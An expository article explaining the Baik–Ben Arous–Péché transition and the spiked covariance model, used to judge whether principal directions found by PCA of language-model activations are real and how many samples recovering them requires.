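# The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition as a test of whether principal directions in neural network activations are real

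## Why PCA of activations finds directions even in noise

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of data varies most. Karl Pearson introduced it in 1901 and Harold Hotelling developed it in 1933. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks now run it on activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. PCA ranks directions from most to least variable even when the data is pure noise, and the top-ranked directions can look like structure. The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition, described by a theorem about large random matrices, is the point at which the leading direction in a sample starts to carry information about a real one.

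### Activation vectors and principal directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network produces an activation vector for every token, which is a list of d numbers. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model in which d is 4,096. Its vectors come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Each vector is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and n vectors form a cloud of points.

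PCA describes the shape of that cloud. The first step is centring: subtract the average vector from every point, so that the cloud sits around the origin. The second is to compute the covariance matrix, a d × d table whose diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates and whose other entries record how far each pair of coordinates rises and falls together. For centred vectors x₁, …, xₙ it is

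S = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Some texts divide by n − 1 instead, which makes no practical difference here. The variance of the data along any unit vector v is vᵀSv, and the first principal direction is the v that maximises it. Each later direction maximises the same quantity among unit vectors orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

These directions are the eigenvectors of S, the vectors v that S stretches without turning, so that Sv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. Variance is largest along the top eigenvector because the variance along any unit vector is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, which is largest when all the weight is on the largest eigenvalue.

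Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, gives an example of a made-up model whose activation vectors have only two coordinates. The coordinates have variances of 0.9 and 3.5 and a covariance of −0.8, so the points form an ellipse whose long axis is tilted about 16 degrees from the second coordinate's axis. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 3.73 and 0.67, so the long axis carries 85% of the variance. From 800 sampled points, Feucht estimated the variances at 0.95 and 3.43 and the covariance at −0.88, which puts the estimated long axis less than two degrees from the true one. PCA works very well here, but there are 400 points for every dimension.

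### What researchers do with the directions

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA in most of these ways in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models play 275 characters, averaged the activations over each character's responses, and ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 vectors per model. They plotted the characters in the top three components. The first component, a candidate concept direction, ran from bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other, and they interpreted it as distance from the model's default assistant persona. To measure dimensionality, they counted the components needed to cover 70% of the variance, which ranged from 4 to 19 depending on the model.

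Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it generates text. Lu and colleagues mainly steered with a difference of means, the average default activation minus the average role-playing activation. It worked as well as the first principal component, and they recommend it because the first component in another model might not be the assistant direction.

Other steering methods do use PCA. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) and *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) both describe collecting activations for pairs of contrasting examples, subtracting one from the other within each pair, and taking the first principal direction of the differences. PCA doesn't determine the sign of this direction, since the variance along v and −v is the same. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering,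 chooses the sign by checking which way the positive examples project.

Many researchers prefer to measure dimensionality with a single number rather than a count of components. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which equals d when all d eigenvalues λᵢ are equal and 1 when only one is above zero.

### The population, the sample and spurious directions

Feucht knew the true covariance because Feucht chose it, but nobody knows it for a real network. This true, or population, covariance is the matrix that unlimited data from the same source would give. Researchers can only compute the sample covariance from the n vectors they have. PCA uses the sample covariance, but the claims people make from it are nearly always about the population.

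When the dimension d is fixed and the number of samples n grows, the sample covariance converges to the population covariance. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer point out in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) that this convergence is no longer guaranteed when d and n are of similar size. In activation studies, n is often similar to d or smaller. Lu and colleagues, for example, had a few hundred role vectors in spaces of several thousand dimensions, though each vector was an average over many responses.

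Here, a direction is spurious if a fresh sample from the same source would not reproduce it. The natural measure of agreement between two directions is their alignment, the squared cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from 0 to 1. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average alignment of 1/4,096, so even modest agreement between independent samples is informative.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, ran this kind of check on the assistant direction in Qwen3-32B. Two independent extractions had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, or alignments (squared cosines) of 0.94 and 0.78. Their direction is a difference of means, but the same check applies to a principal direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) instead uses a bootstrap with 200 resamples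 of the data. In the early layers, the resampled directions had mean cosines of only 0.74 to 0.80 with the full-data direction. Resamples reuse the original examples, so this is an easier test than comparing two fresh samples.

Lu and colleagues have a different kind of evidence for their first component. The characters' positions along it correlate above 0.92 for each of the three pairs of models, and sampling noise in the responses would be unlikely to produce that in all three. However, all three models played the same list of characters, so the agreement does not show what first component a different list would give.

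Being easy to interpret is only weak evidence that a direction is real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods, including probing and sparse autoencoders, produce plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. People can also often find a theme in a list of characters sorted along an arbitrary axis.

### What "noise" means for a deterministic network

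Activations have almost none of what counts as noise in most of statistics, which is measurement error or chance variation in the thing measured. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, one pass through a decoder-only language model gives one hidden-state vector per position, and that vector depends only on the tokens up to that point. The same text therefore gives the same vectors every time, apart from rounding. The central result of *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) is that different prompts give different vectors.

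The activations vary because the texts vary, and the randomness comes from which texts are chosen. "Noise" here means variation that is not aligned with the direction we are looking for. When Lu and colleagues measured ordinary assistant responses to 18,777 chat prompts, the persona components accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the activation variance. They suggest that the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. That remainder is noise in a search for personas, but it might be the signal in a study of syntax.

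### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Suppose there is nothing to find. The vectors are independent, and the population variance is σ² in every direction, a simplification that real activations violate. Every population eigenvalue is then σ², no direction is special, and whatever PCA puts first is spurious. Marchenko and Pastur worked out in 1967 what the sample eigenvalues look like. Let d and n grow together with their ratio c = d/n held fixed. The histogram of sample eigenvalues settles onto the density

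f(λ) = √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)] / (2πcσ²λ) for λ₋ ≤ λ ≤ λ₊,

with edges

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √c)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √c)².

When d exceeds n, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues are zero, because n points can vary in at most n directions. The range from λ₋ to λ₊ is called the bulk, and λ₊ is the bulk edge.

The law describes only the proportions of eigenvalues, so by itself it would allow a few to lie beyond the edge. Bandeira and colleagues note that further results rule this out in the limit, so the largest sample eigenvalue converges to λ₊. The numbers below are for σ² = 1 and d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B.

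| Vectors sampled, n | c = d/n | Lower edge | Upper edge (top sample eigenvalue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.096 | 1.05, plus 3,096 eigenvalues at zero | 9.14 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 |

The true variance is 1 in every direction. With as many vectors as dimensions, the leading direction PCA finds has a measured variance of 4, and with a hundred vectors per dimension the measured variance is still 21% too high. When c, the ratio of dimensions to vectors, is small, the excess is roughly 2√c, so halving it takes about four times as much data. In 4,096 dimensions, getting the top eigenvalue down to 1.01 would take around 165 million vectors.

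Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives a typical sample with d = n = 10 in which the sample eigenvalues run from 0.003 to 3.07, even though all population eigenvalues equal 1. The limiting upper edge of 4 is only a rough guide at that size, since Johnstone calculates a 6% chance that the top eigenvalue exceeds 4.25 with no structure present. By Johnstone's formula, the scale of the top eigenvalue's random fluctuations falls from about 0.5 at d = n = 10 to about 0.01 at d = n = 4,096, so the inflation is close to a fixed quantity for a network of realistic width.

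Bandeira and colleagues simulate an intermediate case, d = 500 and n = 1,000, using data drawn from a distribution with the same variance in every direction. The sorted eigenvalues still fall from well above 1 to well below it, with an upper edge of 2.91, and Bandeira and colleagues warn that a reader could mistake this pattern for low-dimensional structure.

### Why the search inflates the variance

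In the earlier case of d = n = 4,096, with Gaussian data, the sample variance along any one direction chosen before looking at the data is a good estimate of the true variance, which is 1. It falls between about 0.96 and 1.04 in 95% of samples.

PCA, however, fits its direction v to the data, and it can adjust all d coordinates. If v simply points at one of the sampled vectors, that vector contributes about d/n = c to the average, because its squared length is about d. The other vectors are unrelated to v and together contribute about 1, so the sample variance along v is about 1 + c, or 2 when d = n. PCA does better by aligning v slightly with many sampled vectors at once, for a maximum variance of (1 + √c)² = 1 + 2√c + c, or 4 when d = n.

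In a fresh sample, the variance along the chosen direction drops back to about 1, because that direction is unrelated to the new vectors. PCA on the new sample again gives a top eigenvalue near 4, but along a different direction.

The same spreading distorts estimates of dimensionality. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) distinguishes the true participation ratio from the usual estimate, which is computed from sample eigenvalues. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law the average sample eigenvalue stays at 1 but the average squared eigenvalue rises to 1 + c, so data that truly fill all d dimensions appear to fill only d/(1 + c). For d = 4,096 that is 2,048 dimensions when n = 4,096, and 191 when n = 200. A low participation ratio from a few hundred vectors may therefore mostly reflect the small sample. *Intention Collapse* (2026), which uses up to 200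 examples, acknowledges that the sample covariance of N centred vectors has rank at most N − 1, which caps any dimensionality estimate from its eigenvalues. The paper therefore reports how its estimate changes as N goes from 25 to 200.

Real activations presumably contain some true directions. In the simplest version of the problem, which Baron (2026) poses in *Random matrix theory*, each vector is a random multiple of one fixed direction plus noise of equal variance in all directions. The extra variance along the fixed direction pulls the leading sample direction towards it, but PCA also searches the other dimensions and finds directions whose sample variance is high by chance. The problem is to determine how strong the true direction must be, or how many samples are needed, for PCA to find it.

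## The BBP result and where the threshold comes from

### The spiked covariance model

Statisticians call this problem, with a single true direction in uniform noise, the spiked covariance model. In symbols, each vector is

x = σ(√θ u v + ξ),

where v is a fixed unit vector, u is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and ξ is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. In a network, v might be the direction of a concept, u how strongly each text expresses that concept, and ξ everything else about the text. The population covariance is

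Σ = σ²(I + θvvᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. The variance is σ² along every direction orthogonal to v and σ²(1 + θ) along v. The number θ is the spike strength, so a direction with θ = 1 has twice the variance of the background. Its population eigenvalue, in units of σ², is ℓ = 1 + θ.

### What PCA finds on either side of the threshold

Let d and n grow together with c = d/n held fixed, as in the Marchenko–Pastur law. The outcome depends on whether θ exceeds √c, the BBP threshold.

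- If θ > √c, the top sample eigenvalue tends to σ²(1 + θ)(1 + c/θ), which lies above the bulk edge. The alignment between the top sample direction and v tends to (1 − c/θ²)/(1 + c/θ).
- If θ ≤ √c, the top sample eigenvalue tends to the bulk edge, σ²(1 + √c)², just as it would if v did not exist. The alignment tends to 0.

The table gives these limits for σ² = 1 and c = 1, meaning there are as many vectors as dimensions. The threshold is then θ = 1 and the bulk edge is 4.

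| Spike strength θ | Population eigenvalue ℓ | Top sample eigenvalue | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.01 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.17 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 11 | 12.1 | 0.90 |

A direction with 50% more variance than any other in the population has no detectable effect on the top sample direction. At θ = 2, the top sample direction is 45 degrees from the true one, which is a poor estimate by everyday standards but far better than chance in thousands of dimensions.

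Just above the threshold, the alignment grows faster than the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue exceeds the bulk edge by exactly (θ − √c)²/θ, while the alignment grows in proportion to θ − √c. With c = 1 and θ = 1.1, the alignment is already 0.09, but the eigenvalue is less than 0.01 above the edge.

Bandeira and colleagues show both outcomes in simulations with d = 500 and n = 1,000, where the threshold is about 0.71. With θ = 1.5, one eigenvalue stands clear of the bulk, near the predicted 3.33. With θ = 0.5, the histogram looks the same as it does for pure noise. (Their preprint has a misprint in the alignment formula: the denominator should be 1 + c/θ, not 1 + c/θ².)

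The alignment stays below 1 whenever c is above zero, however strong the direction is. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives the same limit as (θ² − c)/(θ² + cθ) and concludes that the leading sample direction converges to the true one only if c tends to 0. Above the threshold, PCA therefore recovers the direction only partially, and the alignment formula gives the degree of recovery.

### Deriving the top eigenvalue

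*Finite Sample Approximation Results for Principal Component Analysis* (Nadler, 2008) derives both limits with little more than linear algebra. We set σ² = 1 and rotate the coordinates so that v is the first axis. The rotation loses no generality because Gaussian noise with equal variance in all directions has the same distribution after any rotation. The first coordinate of each vector then has variance ℓ = 1 + θ, and the other d − 1 coordinates contain only noise.

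Next, rotate those d − 1 noise coordinates among themselves so that their own sample covariance becomes diagonal. The full sample covariance then has nonzero entries only in its first row, its first column and its diagonal, a pattern known as an arrowhead matrix:

```
a    b₂   b₃   …   b_d
b₂   μ₂   0    …   0
b₃   0    μ₃   …   0
⋮    ⋮    ⋮        ⋮
b_d  0    0    …   μ_d
```

Here a is the sample variance along v, which tends to ℓ. The μⱼ are the eigenvalues of the noise alone, and they follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Each bⱼ is the sample covariance between v and one of the noise's principal directions. The population covariances are zero, but in a finite sample bⱼ has variance ℓμⱼ/n. Each bⱼ is small, but there are d − 1 of them, so their combined effect does not vanish as d and n grow in proportion.

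Suppose w = (w₁, …, w_d) is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue λ. Row j of the eigenvector equation is bⱼw₁ + μⱼwⱼ = λwⱼ, which gives

wⱼ = bⱼw₁/(λ − μⱼ).

Substituting this into the first row and dividing by w₁ leaves a single equation for λ:

λ − a = Σⱼ bⱼ²/(λ − μⱼ).

As λ increases above the largest noise eigenvalue, the left side rises steadily while the right side falls from infinity towards zero. The two sides therefore meet exactly once, so the top sample eigenvalue always lies above the largest noise eigenvalue. The remaining question is whether a gap between these two eigenvalues survives as d and n become large.

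In that limit a becomes ℓ, and the sum becomes an average over the Marchenko–Pastur density f:

λ − ℓ = ℓq(λ), where q(λ) = c ∫ x f(x)/(λ − x) dx.

Nadler works out the integral for c = 1. Bandeira and colleagues give it for every c, and in the present notation their result is

q(λ) = ½[λ − 1 − c − √((λ − λ₋)(λ − λ₊))],

where λ₋ and λ₊ are the edges of the bulk. This looks unpleasant, but it is just the smaller root of the quadratic q² − (λ − 1 − c)q + c = 0. Rearranging the quadratic gives λ = (1 + q)(1 + c/q). The equation to be solved is λ = ℓ(1 + q). Comparing the two gives ℓ = 1 + c/q, and hence

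q = c/θ and λ = (1 + θ)(1 + c/θ).

The threshold arises because q must be the smaller root of the quadratic. The two roots multiply to c, so the smaller one is at most √c. It equals √c when λ is at the bulk edge and shrinks as λ moves away from the edge. So q = c/θ is a solution only when c/θ ≤ √c, or equivalently θ ≥ √c. For a weaker direction, the equation has no solution beyond the edge, and the gap between the top eigenvalue and the noise closes as d and n grow.

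The quantity q measures how far chance covariances with the noise push the top eigenvalue above ℓ. Noise directions with eigenvalues just below λ push hardest, but few are that close when λ is near the upper edge of the bulk, because the density of noise eigenvalues falls to zero there like the square root of the distance to the edge. The total push therefore stays finite, reaching √c when λ touches the edge. A weak direction would need a push larger than √c to clear the bulk.

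Bandeira and colleagues derive the same condition differently. They write the sample covariance, up to a change of basis, as a pure-noise sample covariance multiplied by I + θvvᵀ. A fixed direction v has a squared component of about 1/d along each eigenvector of the noise matrix, which gives q(λ) = c/θ.

### Deriving the alignment

The formula for wⱼ already contains the eigenvector. Setting w₁ = 1, the alignment with v is the square of the first entry divided by the squared length of the whole vector:

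alignment = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ bⱼ²/(λ − μⱼ)²).

The sum resembles the earlier one, except that the distances λ − μⱼ are now squared. In the limit it equals −ℓ times the derivative of q with respect to λ. Differentiating λ = (1 + q)(1 + c/q) and inserting q = c/θ gives a value of ℓc/(θ² − c), so

alignment = (θ² − c)/(θ² + cθ) = (1 − c/θ²)/(1 + c/θ).

The sum with squared distances grows without limit as θ falls to √c, and the alignment falls to zero. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, use the same divergence to prove that the alignment is zero at and below the threshold, where λ sits at the bulk edge. The bulk thins out enough near its edge to keep the sum for the eigenvalue finite there, but not the sum with squared distances. The sample direction is then made up almost entirely of noise directions from near the edge.

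### The map from population to sample eigenvalue

In terms of ℓ, the limiting sample eigenvalue above the threshold is

ρ(ℓ) = ℓ + cℓ/(ℓ − 1).

Its slope is 1 − c/(ℓ − 1)². For ℓ above 1, the slope is zero only at ℓ = 1 + √c, where the curve reaches its minimum. The value there is

(1 + √c) + c(1 + √c)/√c = (1 + √c)²,

which is the bulk edge. The outlier eigenvalue therefore joins the bulk smoothly as θ falls, with no jump.

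Johnstone and Yang write the alignment as the slope of ρ(ℓ) multiplied by ℓ/ρ(ℓ). As the slope falls, the sample eigenvalue responds less to changes in the true variance and the sample direction becomes less aligned with the true one, until both effects vanish at zero slope. For θ = 2 and c = 1, the slope is 0.75 and ℓ/ρ is 3/4.5, so the alignment is 0.5.

The formula does not apply to the left of the curve's minimum, where the curve rises again. With c = 1, it gives a sample eigenvalue of 4.5 for θ = 0.5, the same as for θ = 2, but the real limit for θ = 0.5 is 4. For θ = 0.5, the value 4.5 comes from the larger root of the quadratic, which the derivation rules out.

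### Who proved what

In 1956, long before the threshold was known, D. N. Lawley published an approximation for the average sample eigenvalues when d is fixed and n is large. Nadler points out that applying it to a single spike gives ℓ + ((d − 1)/n) · ℓ/(ℓ − 1), which is the map above. Lawley's approximation has further terms, which cancel each other when d grows along with n, although they do not vanish individually. The first two terms do not show where the formula stops being valid.

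Physicists found the transition in the 1990s while studying how a learning system could pick out a direction from unlabelled examples. Nadler credits two 1994 papers, one by Biehl and Mietzner and the other by Watkin and Nadal. Both used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials. They called the effect "retarded learning", meaning that the system learns nothing about the direction until the number of examples per dimension passes a critical value.

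In 2001 the statistician Iain Johnstone examined 162 recordings of one speech sound, each measured at 256 points, and found that several sample eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Johnstone proposed the spiked model as a possible explanation, which raised the question of how large a population eigenvalue must be to produce such an outlier.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, studied Gaussian data with complex-valued entries and at least as many samples as dimensions. They proved that the top eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if some population eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √c, and they found its limiting distribution below, at and above this threshold. They restricted the proof to complex data because it started from an exact formula for an integral over all unitary matrices (the complex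 counterpart of rotations), and no such formula was known for real data. They conjectured that real data would have the same threshold and the same scales of fluctuation, but different limiting distributions. They wrote that the critical value came out of the details of the calculation and that "we do not have an intuitive reason yet" for it, apart from a heuristic argument based on a model of paths through a random grid. Their theorem does not cover the direction of the top eigenvector.

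Neural network activations are real numbers and rarely Gaussian, so the more relevant theorem for them is in Baik and Silverstein's *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (2004). It covers real and complex data, every value of c, and any distribution of the underlying independent entries with a finite fourth moment, which excludes only very heavy tails. Baik and Silverstein tested it on simulated data with d = 1,000, n = 2,000 and population eigenvalues of 3 and 4, for which the predicted sample eigenvalues are 3.75 and 4.67. Gaussian data gave 3.78 and 4.59, and data built from random entries of −1 and +1, which are far from Gaussian, gave 3.76 and 4.67.

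Debashis Paul worked on the problem independently at the same time and derived the eigenvector limit for real Gaussian data with c below 1. Nadler then gave the short derivation above, which allows u to have any distribution with a finite fourth moment but still assumes Gaussian noise. Johnstone and Yang collect proofs that also allow non-Gaussian noise, as long as its coordinates are independent, with equal variances and finite fourth moments. They credit the eigenvector limit in that setting to Lee and colleagues (2010).

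The real case of the 2005 conjecture took longer to prove because it concerns exact distributions close to the threshold. In *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, Bloemendal and Virág (2011) proved it for a single spike and removed the restriction on the ratio of samples to dimensions.

### How the top eigenvalue fluctuates

In a finite sample the top eigenvalue scatters around its limit, and the amount of scatter also changes at the threshold. Below the threshold, the fluctuations are of order n^(−2/3) and follow the Tracy–Widom distribution, a skewed distribution that describes the largest eigenvalue of many kinds of large random matrix. In the limit, a direction below the threshold leaves the top eigenvalue's distribution the same as for pure noise. Féral and Péché (2009), in *The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population*, proved this for a class of non-Gaussian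 data with symmetric distributions and light tails.

The density of the bulk falls to zero like a square root at the edge, so the number of eigenvalues within a distance ε of the edge is roughly proportional to nε^(3/2). That number is about one when ε is about n^(−2/3), so this is the typical spacing at the edge, and the top eigenvalue fluctuates by a similar amount.

Above the threshold the top eigenvalue behaves more like an ordinary variance estimate, an average over n samples. Its scatter is Gaussian on the larger scale n^(−1/2). For real Gaussian data with σ² = 1, its variance is approximately

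2ℓ²(1 − c/θ²)/n.

With d = n = 4,096 and θ = 2, the predicted eigenvalue is 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.06, which puts it more than eight standard deviations from the bulk edge. At θ = 1.1, the predicted eigenvalue is only 0.009 above the edge. The top noise eigenvalue varies randomly by about the same amount at this size, so the eigenvalue alone would provide very little evidence about whether the direction is real.

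For non-Gaussian data, the sample eigenvalue has the same limit but a different variance. Johnstone and Yang's variance formula has an extra term for the fourth cumulant of the variation along v, and this cumulant is positive when the tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. A concept that is absent from most texts and very strong in a few would have heavy tails of this kind, so the eigenvalue of its direction would vary more from sample to sample than the Gaussian formula gives.

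The threshold is sharp only in the limit. At any finite size, the fluctuations change gradually from one kind to the other as ℓ crosses a narrow window around it. Bloemendal and Virág describe a family of distributions that applies when ℓ is within order n^(−1/3) of 1 + √c, and n^(−1/3) is about 0.06 for n = 4,096.

### Several true directions

Real activations would have more than one true direction. The theory still applies if the number of true directions stays fixed while d and n grow. In the limit, whether a direction produces an outlier eigenvalue depends only on whether its own strength θ exceeds √c. If it does, the direction produces one outlier, at the position the single-spike formula gives. The number of outliers therefore equals the number of directions above the threshold, which may be smaller than the total number of true directions.

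Baik and Silverstein also treat directions with unusually little variance. When c is below 1, a population eigenvalue under 1 − √c produces an outlier beneath the bulk. When c is above 1, small population eigenvalues have no visible effect.

If the strengths are all different, each sample direction above the threshold partly aligns with its own true direction and not with the others. Johnstone and Yang prove this by showing that the part of the sample direction outside the noise coordinates converges to the correct true direction. So when n is large enough, almost all the error in the full sample direction comes from noise rather than from other concepts.

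How large n must be depends on how close the strengths are. For Gaussian data, the leftover component of one sample direction along another true direction has a typical size of

√(ℓ₁ℓ₂) / (|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| √(n(1 − c/θ₁²))),

where ℓ₁ and θ₁ belong to the direction being estimated and ℓ₂ to the other. Take d = n = 4,096 again. With population eigenvalues of 4 and 3, the component is about 0.06, which is negligible for most purposes. With 4 and 3.9, the formula gives 0.65. An approximation meant for small errors has broken down at that point, and the two sample directions are likely to be substantial mixtures of the true ones.

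When two orthogonal directions have exactly equal strength, more data does not help PCA separate them. Suppose both have θ = 3. Every direction in the plane they span also has θ = 3, so the population covariance identifies the plane but not a particular pair of axes within it. PCA still returns two perpendicular axes, but chance determines their orientation within the plane.

This can be hard to see from the eigenvalues, because the two sample eigenvalues differ in a finite sample even though they tend to the same limit. Shi (2013), in *Asymptotic Joint Distribution of Extreme Sample Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors*, calls such a group a pack and shows that its members scatter on the scale n^(−1/2) like the eigenvalues of a small random Gaussian matrix. The eigenvalues of such a matrix tend to be spaced apart, so the first component will usually look a little stronger than the second even though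 the two are equally strong in the population.

*Limiting Laws for Divergent Spiked Eigenvalues and Largest Non-spiked Eigenvalue* (2017) shows that when the spikes grow with the dimension, the angle between each true direction and the space spanned by the matching sample directions tends to zero. When the spikes have fixed strength, the subspace is only partly recovered. By the same argument as for a single direction, the share of each sample direction's squared length that lies in the true subspace tends to (1 − c/θ²)/(1 + c/θ). A researcher who wants to interpret components one at a time therefore needs to treat two outliers of similar size together and interpret the plane they span.

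### Three thresholds that are easy to confuse

The same transition has three numerical forms, depending on the quantity in question. With σ² = 1:

| Quantity | Compare it with | Value when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spike strength θ | √c | 1 |
| Population eigenvalue ℓ = 1 + θ | 1 + √c | 2 |
| Sample eigenvalue λ | (1 + √c)² | 4 |

PCA reports only the sample eigenvalue. Comparing it with 1 + √c is far too permissive. When c = 1, a measured eigenvalue of 3 would pass, although pure noise produces eigenvalues up to 4. Requiring the population eigenvalue to exceed the bulk edge is too strict, because it would dismiss a direction with ℓ = 3, which PCA recovers with an alignment of 0.5. Noise pushes the sample eigenvalue up, so a true variance just over 2 is enough to produce a measured variance above 4.

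To get from a measured outlier back to the spike strength, solve the eigenvalue formula for θ and take the larger solution:

θ = ½[λ − 1 − c + √((λ − 1 − c)² − 4c)].

A measured eigenvalue of 4.5 with c = 1 gives θ = 2. Taking θ = λ − 1 would give 3.5, which overstates the true strength by 75%.

Papers also differ in their units and symbols. Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, define θ as the extra variance without dividing it by σ², so their threshold is σ²√c. Several papers use γ for the shape of the data but define it differently. It is d/n for Johnstone and Yang, n/d for Féral and Péché, √(d/n) for Bloemendal and Virág, and √(n/d) for Baik and colleagues. A threshold of 1 + √γ in one paper is therefore the same as 1 + 1/√γ, 1 + γ or 1 + 1/γ in another, and copying a formula without its definitions can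 reverse the dependence on sample size.

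## How many samples a direction needs

The network's architecture fixes d, and the spike strength θ depends on the network and the texts, so the number of vectors n is usually the only quantity a researcher can choose. Since c = d/n, the condition θ > √c rearranges to

n > d/θ².

Baron calls the right-hand side the critical number of samples. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction with strength θ = 1 needs more than 4,096 vectors, one with θ = 0.5 needs more than 16,384, and one with θ = 0.1 needs more than 409,600. Halving θ quadruples the critical number. The formula assumes that the vectors are independent and that the background has equal variance in every direction. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so for them n is the effective sample size, which can be far smaller than the number of tokens.

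*The Phase Transition in Online PCA* (Dey, 2026) cites a proof that no method can beat PCA at detecting a direction about which nothing is known in advance. Other methods can do better when the direction has a known structure, such as having only a few nonzero coordinates.

Dey studies Oja's algorithm, which updates a running estimate one vector at a time and never stores the covariance matrix. But even with the best step size for crossing the threshold, it needs n > d ln(d)/θ², about eight times as many vectors as ordinary PCA when d = 4,096. At that step size and θ = 0.5, the alignment levels off at 0.40 no matter how many more vectors it processes. A smaller step gives a better final alignment but takes longer to find the direction.

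### The threshold as a share of variance

Researchers often describe a component by the percentage of variance it explains. In the population, the total variance is σ²(d + θ), so the extra variance along the true direction makes up a share

f = θ/(d + θ).

For a weak direction this is close to θ/d. Substituting θ = fd into n > d/θ² gives

n > 1/(f²d), or equivalently f > 1/√(nd).

With d = 4,096, a direction whose extra variance is 0.1% of the total has θ ≈ 4.1 and needs about 244 vectors. If the 0.1% also includes the background variance that every direction has, θ is about 3.1 and the direction needs about 427 vectors.

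For a fixed share f, a larger d means fewer samples, because the background variance is spread over more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.1% of the variance is about four times the variance of an average direction. In 1,000 dimensions, it is only about equal to the average, and detecting the direction takes 1,000 vectors.

In this rule, f is a share of the population variance, whereas PCA software reports a share of the sample variance. With 244 vectors of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, the top component explains about 0.63% of the sample variance. Anyone who used that figure as f would wrongly conclude that the direction's share of the population variance was more than six times the threshold.

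### Samples for a given accuracy

At n = d/θ² the limiting alignment is still zero, and PCA is only starting to learn the direction. To find the sample size for a chosen alignment q, set the alignment formula (θ² − c)/(θ² + cθ) equal to q and solve for c. The result is c = (1 − q)θ²/(1 + qθ), or

n = d(1 + qθ)/((1 − q)θ²).

Setting q = 0 gives back the threshold. The table shows the number of vectors per dimension, n/d.

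| Spike strength θ | Threshold | Alignment 0.5 | Alignment 0.9 | Alignment 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 210 | 1,090 | 10,990 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 58 | 598 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 19 | 199 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 7 | 74.5 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 2.2 | 23.8 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1 | 10.9 |

For θ = 0.5 and d = 4,096, the threshold is 16,384 vectors, but an alignment of 0.9 takes about 238,000.

If n is m times the threshold d/θ², the formula for the alignment simplifies to (m − 1)/(m + θ). With θ = 0.5, the alignment is 0.40 at twice the threshold and 0.86 at ten times the threshold. An alignment of 0.40 corresponds to an angle of 51 degrees. If a researcher steers a model with that direction, 60% of the steering vector's squared length is noise.

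A strong direction passes the threshold with very few samples, but estimating it well takes many times more. A direction with θ = 10 passes at one sample per hundred dimensions, but an alignment of 0.9 requires a hundred times as many, or one sample per dimension. For large θ, the number of samples needed to pass the threshold falls like 1/θ², while the number needed for a good estimate falls only like 1/θ.

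### Working back from a measured eigenvalue

These formulas need θ, which nobody knows before collecting data. A pilot sample can supply it if the top eigenvalue is an outlier. First divide that eigenvalue by σ², which the average of the remaining sample eigenvalues estimates well (counting the zeros when d exceeds n). Call the result λ. The estimate of θ is then the larger root of

θ² − (λ − 1 − c)θ + c = 0.

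Suppose a pilot sample of 16,384 vectors in 4,096 dimensions gives λ = 2.6. Here c = 0.25 and the bulk edge is 2.25, so the eigenvalue is an outlier. The equation becomes θ² − 1.35θ + 0.25 = 0, with roots 1.13 and 0.22. The estimate is the larger root, θ = 1.13, so the true variance along the direction is 2.13 rather than the measured 2.6. The alignment formula gives 0.66. Raising the alignment to 0.9 would take about 65,000 vectors, four times the pilot sample.

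The estimate of θ also has an error bar. For Gaussian data, dividing the standard deviation of the outlier by the slope of the eigenvalue formula, 1 − c/θ², gives a standard deviation for θ of

(1 + θ)√(2/(n(1 − c/θ²))).

In the example this is 0.026, so θ is probably between 1.08 and 1.18, and the alignment between 0.64 and 0.68.

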